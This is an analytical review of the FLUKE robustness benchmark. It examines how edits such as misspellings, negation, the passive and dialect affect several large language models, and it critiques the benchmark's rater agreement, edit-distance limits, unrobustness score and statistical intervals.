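Most tests had about 100 edited texts per task, although the percentages in the results imply only about 70 for swapped roles. For two tasks that require longer answers, school maths problems and following instructions, the researchers used only the 13 most reliable tests. For these tasks, they skipped the first round of checks and did the second themselves.

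The second round also catches edits that change the correct answer. In one maths problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a varsity team. The question is how many pupils are not on a team. The answer is 17, but it becomes 7 if the text is edited to say that these pupils are "not" on a team. The researchers kept this edit and changed the answer. They rejected another edit that turned three "blue birds" into "sprat birds", because nobody could then say how many blue birds there were.

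Negation changed the correct answer for 53% of film reviews. These edits test whether the model's answer changes too, but they are not adversarial examples.

Paying the raters cost over €7,200, and they often disagreed in the first round. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.14 for derived words to 0.53 for casual style. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that this measure doesn't suit their design and that 78–91% of raters typically agreed with the majority. But each text had only two to four usable ratings, and in groups that small, even random yes-or-no answers would put 69–75% of raters in the majority on average.

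### What edit distance measures

The character count in step 2 is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The researchers use it to make sure they can attribute a failure to one linguistic feature rather than to many changes. Their example, "everyone loves dogs", shows the problem with this. The table adds three more edits of the same sentence.

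| Edited sentence | Distance | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| evryone loves dogs | 1 | Spelling |
| everyone loved dogs | 1 | Tense |
| everyone loves hogs | 1 | Meaning |
| everyone adores dogs | 3 | Word choice |
| no one loves dogs | 5 | Meaning, which is now the opposite |
| dogs are loved by everyone | 18 | Sentence structure |

The passive has a distance of 18 even though it keeps the meaning, which the "no one" edit reverses with a distance of only 5. Three edits have a distance of 1, and each changes a different property. Because the distance counts characters, it shows very little about how many properties have changed, or which ones.

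A distance limit can still catch a version that GPT-4o has completely rewritten, especially if each test has its own limit. The paper doesn't give the limits, but any limit that allows the passive of this sentence must be at least 18. Replacing "loved" with "liked" adds at most two more, so a limit of 20 would also allow a passive that weakens the meaning.

The raters are a better safeguard, though they are not always told to look for side effects. The instructions for derived words limit the edit to one word, but they include "he uncorked a bottle" and "he corked a bottle" as an example of a correct edit, even though "corked" reverses the meaning.

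### Which tests isolate one property

Edits to spelling, capitals and punctuation come closest to changing only one property, because a reader sees the same words in the same order. Putting a sentence in the passive changes little else, though it shifts the emphasis and adds "was" and "by". Swapping Bob and Bill changes the meaning while keeping every word.

The style, dialect and length edits don't isolate a single property, and the researchers say that the style and dialect edits affect all aspects of the language. When "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", the review that Iyyer and colleagues' network had reordered, becomes "It's no fun seeing a kid suffer", the opening, the noun, the verb and the word for "child" change as well as the register. The dialect edit "He dun wan say no" changes spelling, vocabulary and grammar together, and arguably means that he doesn't want to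 say no rather than that he wouldn't. The rule-based programs in the section on dialects can change one feature at a time, whereas FLUKE's dialect test can only show that a model has trouble with Singapore English as GPT-4o writes it. Shortening a text usually removes information or changes the structure. In the example about a lion and a fish, the shorter version loses "it", the pronoun that a question might be about.

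Some other tests combine several kinds of edit under one name. "Concept" includes synonyms, broader and narrower terms, idioms and invented words, as when a "crack" in a bowl becomes a "vibble". Swapping in a synonym tests the model's vocabulary, whereas swapping in "vibble" tests whether the model can manage without a familiar word. None of the 17 tests changes only an inflection.

### The unrobustness score

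For each text $i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the model is right on the original and 0 if it is wrong, and let $m_i$ be the same for the edited version. The unrobustness score over $N$ texts is

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert m_i-o_i\rvert.$$

For recognising names, $o_i$ and $m_i$ are F1 scores between 0 and 1 instead.

The score counts improvements as well as losses. If an edit makes a model lose 8 answers in 100 and gain 6, $U$ is 14, although accuracy has fallen by only two points. Otmakhova and colleagues count both because, they argue, a model that gets a question right only after an edit is relying on how the text is written. That is reasonable, but a high score may not mean that users get worse answers. When the researchers replaced names and places with ones from regions such as Central Asia or Oceania, the models' $U$ scores for recognising names were between 22 and 29, the highest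 in that task. In most of these cases, the edit had made the names easier to find.

$U$ also picks up random variation. Suppose a model gets text $i$ right with probability $p_i$ each time it answers, and the edit makes no difference at all. The expected score is then

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}2p_i(1-p_i).$$

A model with a 90% chance of being right on each text would score 18 even if the edits had no effect on it. It would score 5 if it always gave the same answer on 90 out of 100 texts and had an even chance of being right on each of the other 10.

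The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 at temperature 0, which makes their answers nearly repeatable. They ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, at temperature 1, so these models may answer the same question differently each time. This difference matters when comparing the models. Running every original text twice would show how much of the score is noise and give testers a baseline to compare the edits with.

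### Results by task

The table gives each model's average score over all the tests in a task. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are small models that the researchers fine-tuned for each classification task.

| Task | Three fine-tuned models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.3–7.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Whether a remark contradicts a dialogue | 7.8–8.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
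| Whom a pronoun refers to | 11.9–13.2 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Recognising names | 7.4–8.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| School maths problems | – | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | – | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

The confidence intervals that the paper prints beside these averages, such as 4.1 to 14.5 for GPT-5 on pronouns, are averages of the intervals for the separate tests, so they are much wider than an interval for the average itself would be. Each average covers at least 1,300 texts. If we treat the texts as independent, a gap of about two points between two models on the same task is more than chance would usually produce. That threshold would be somewhat higher if the tests share many of their original texts.

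By this standard, GPT-5 was more robust than most of the others on pronouns, and Claude 3.5 was less robust than the other large models on film reviews. Llama 3.1 did best on dialogues and worst on maths. No model was best on every task. GPT-4o, which wrote the edits, didn't have the lowest score on any task, so it doesn't seem to have gained much from being tested on its own edits.

Single tests are much less precise. The next table shows four of them for GPT-5, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

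| Task | Spelling | Active to passive | Casual style | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0 (0–4) | 5 (2–11) | 3 (1–9) | 17 (11–25) |
| Dialogues | 1 (0–5) | 9 (5–16) | 6 (3–13) | 25 (18–34) |
| Pronouns | 7 (4–14) | 10 (5–17) | 14 (9–22) | 22 (15–32) |
| Names | 7 (4–11) | 8 (4–13) | 7 (4–11) | 11 (7–15) |
| Maths | 1 (0–5) | 1 (0–5) | 4 (2–10) | 7 (3–14) |
| Instructions | 6 (3–13) | 6 (3–13) | 7 (3–14) | 23 (16–32) |

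The paper gives an interval of exactly zero for the first cell. The table uses 0–4 instead, because the method that fits the paper's other intervals gives that range for no changes in 100 texts.

Negation is clearly worse than spelling on four of the six tasks, where their intervals don't overlap. The intervals for the passive and casual style overlap with those for spelling on every task. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is real, and the difference between 9 changes and 1 on dialogues is probably more than chance. But with this many comparisons, a few will look convincing by luck.

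### Negation

Negation had the highest score of any test for all five large models on dialogues, maths and instructions. On film reviews it was the highest for all except Llama 3.1, which scored slightly higher on the appraisal test (16.0 compared with 15.6). On pronouns it was the highest for three of the five. It had little effect on recognising names, as one would expect, since "Ronald will not travel to Iceland" contains the same names as "Ronald will travel to Iceland".

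Part of the difference comes from the design. A misspelling doesn't change the correct answer, so a model passes by giving the same answer as before. A negation often does change it, so the model has to solve a new problem whose correct answer depends on the raters. The raters agreed only moderately on labels for negated film reviews (0.54 on the agreement scale) and even less on dialogues (0.39). Some edits are hard to judge, such as "They were not unafraid of the robots".

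The results on film reviews suggest that doubtful labels account for some of the score. All five large models scored between 15.6 and 17.7, a difference of two reviews out of 96. Such different models are unlikely to have almost the same weakness, but they would all lose points on the same mislabelled reviews.

The models do differ on maths problems, which have definite answers. With negation, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored 7 and 9, and the other three scored 15 to 18. The models' individual intervals overlap, but results changed on 8% of the problems for the two reasoning models together and 16% for the other three, which is probably a real difference. The researchers attribute the failures to memorised solutions. If they are right, many of the wrong answers should match the answers to the original problems, such as 17 instead of 7 for the class with the varsity team.

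### Fluent changes and typing errors

Otmakhova and colleagues also conclude that fluent changes, such as a new structure or style, do more harm than typing errors. The averages behind this claim cover different sets of tasks. The spelling average includes only film reviews, dialogues and maths, and leaves out the three tasks on which the large models were most sensitive to misspellings. The style average includes those three tasks but leaves out film reviews and dialogues. The mismatch may be an accident, because the tables for different tasks use slightly different names for the same groups of tests.

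Averaging the five large models' published scores over all six tasks gives a fairer comparison. The last column leaves out the pronoun task.

| Test | All six tasks | Without pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Punctuation | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Capitals | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Concept | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Casual style | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Active to passive | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Negation | 19.0 | 17.9 |

Negation stands out for the harm it did, with or without the pronoun task. Changing a sentence to the passive or to a casual style did more harm than changing its spelling, but without the pronoun task, hardly more than changing its capitals. Changing capitals did the most harm where they carry information, in recognising names and in following instructions about capital letters.

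The edits also differ in size, as Kostić and colleagues' new words and new structures did. A misspelling affects one word, whereas a change of style may affect nearly every word. FLUKE's results don't show whether ten misspellings in a text would do less harm than a casual rewrite.

On pronouns, the passive had a large effect on several models. T5 scored 41 (32–51), Llama 3.1 scored 31 (22–40) and GPT-4o scored 26 (19–36), compared with 10 (5–17) for GPT-5. The intervals for the first three don't overlap with GPT-5's, so this difference holds. The passive may be harder here because it changes which person comes first. "He" is Billy in both "Billy beat Tommy because he had trained hard" and "Tommy was beaten by Billy because he had trained hard", but Tommy is the subject of the second sentence. A model that links "he" to the subject would wrongly choose Tommy there.

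### Reasoning and size

The reasoning models did well on pronouns and maths but badly on recognising names. Otmakhova and colleagues call this weakness surprising, but it may be mostly noise. Except on the test that replaces names and places, DeepSeek R1 scored between 8.2 and 15.2 on every name-recognition test, even when the edit was a single misspelling. Llama 3.1, at temperature 0, scored below 5 on ten of the same sixteen tests. If R1 gave slightly different lists of names each time, it would be expected to score fairly high on every kind of edit. The score for this task is especially sensitive to such differences because one extra or missing name changes F1.

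The researchers also say that the reasoning models do worse than the others on dialogues. But the reasoning models' scores of 8.4 and 8.2 are about the same as GPT-4o's 8.3, so only Llama 3.1, and perhaps Claude 3.5, did better.

Adding a sentence that told GPT-5 which edit the text contained made no consistent difference to its score. On average, the score fell by 0.2 points, but in individual tests the change ranged from a fall of 5.2 to a rise of 6.0. If the added sentence had no effect, these changes show how far a score based on 100 texts can move by chance.

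To test the effect of size, the researchers ran three versions of Llama 3.1 on the maths problems. The average score fell from 10.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version to 4.2 for the 70-billion one, then rose to 5.5 for the 405-billion one, though this rise could be chance. With the first increase in size, the score for spelling fell from 10 to 2, while the score for negation fell only from 22 to 17. The researchers conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. The figures fit that conclusion, but the intervals for negation overlap almost completely, and errors in the answers to the negated problems would also keep the negation score high at every size.

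Newer models have replaced all those FLUKE tested, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The prompts, edits and scripts are public, so anyone could run the tests again.

### What a search would add

FLUKE makes one edit of each kind to a text and records the effect. This is close to an average-case test, except that the edits reflect the changes GPT-4o tends to make, and nobody knows how often real writers make the same ones. A worst-case test would search for the most damaging edit of each kind.

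How much a search would add depends on the property. "Everyone loves dogs" has only one natural passive, so there is nothing to search. But there are 17 ways to drop one letter from it and 14 ways to swap two neighbouring letters within a word. GPT-5's score of 0 for spelling on film reviews means that one misspelling per review never changed whether GPT-5 was right, but other misspellings might have. In Tan and colleagues' tests with Morpheus, a model that hardly reacted to random inflections lost 9 points when the inflections were chosen by a search.

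*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a simple search of this kind, which uses Polyjuice to generate many versions of a sentence and keeps those that change the model's prediction most. Such a search could select bad edits. One of the 17 ways to drop a letter gives "everyone love dogs", which changes the inflection instead of misspelling a word. For the concept test, raters rejected a quarter of GPT-4o's edits. If a search chose from ten such unchecked edits for each text, and the bad ones were spread at random, about 94% of the texts would have at least one bad edit.

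People would therefore have to check the edits that the search selects. For each text, they would check the most damaging edit first, and the next most damaging only if they rejected it. For 100 texts, that might take only a few times as much work as FLUKE's first round.
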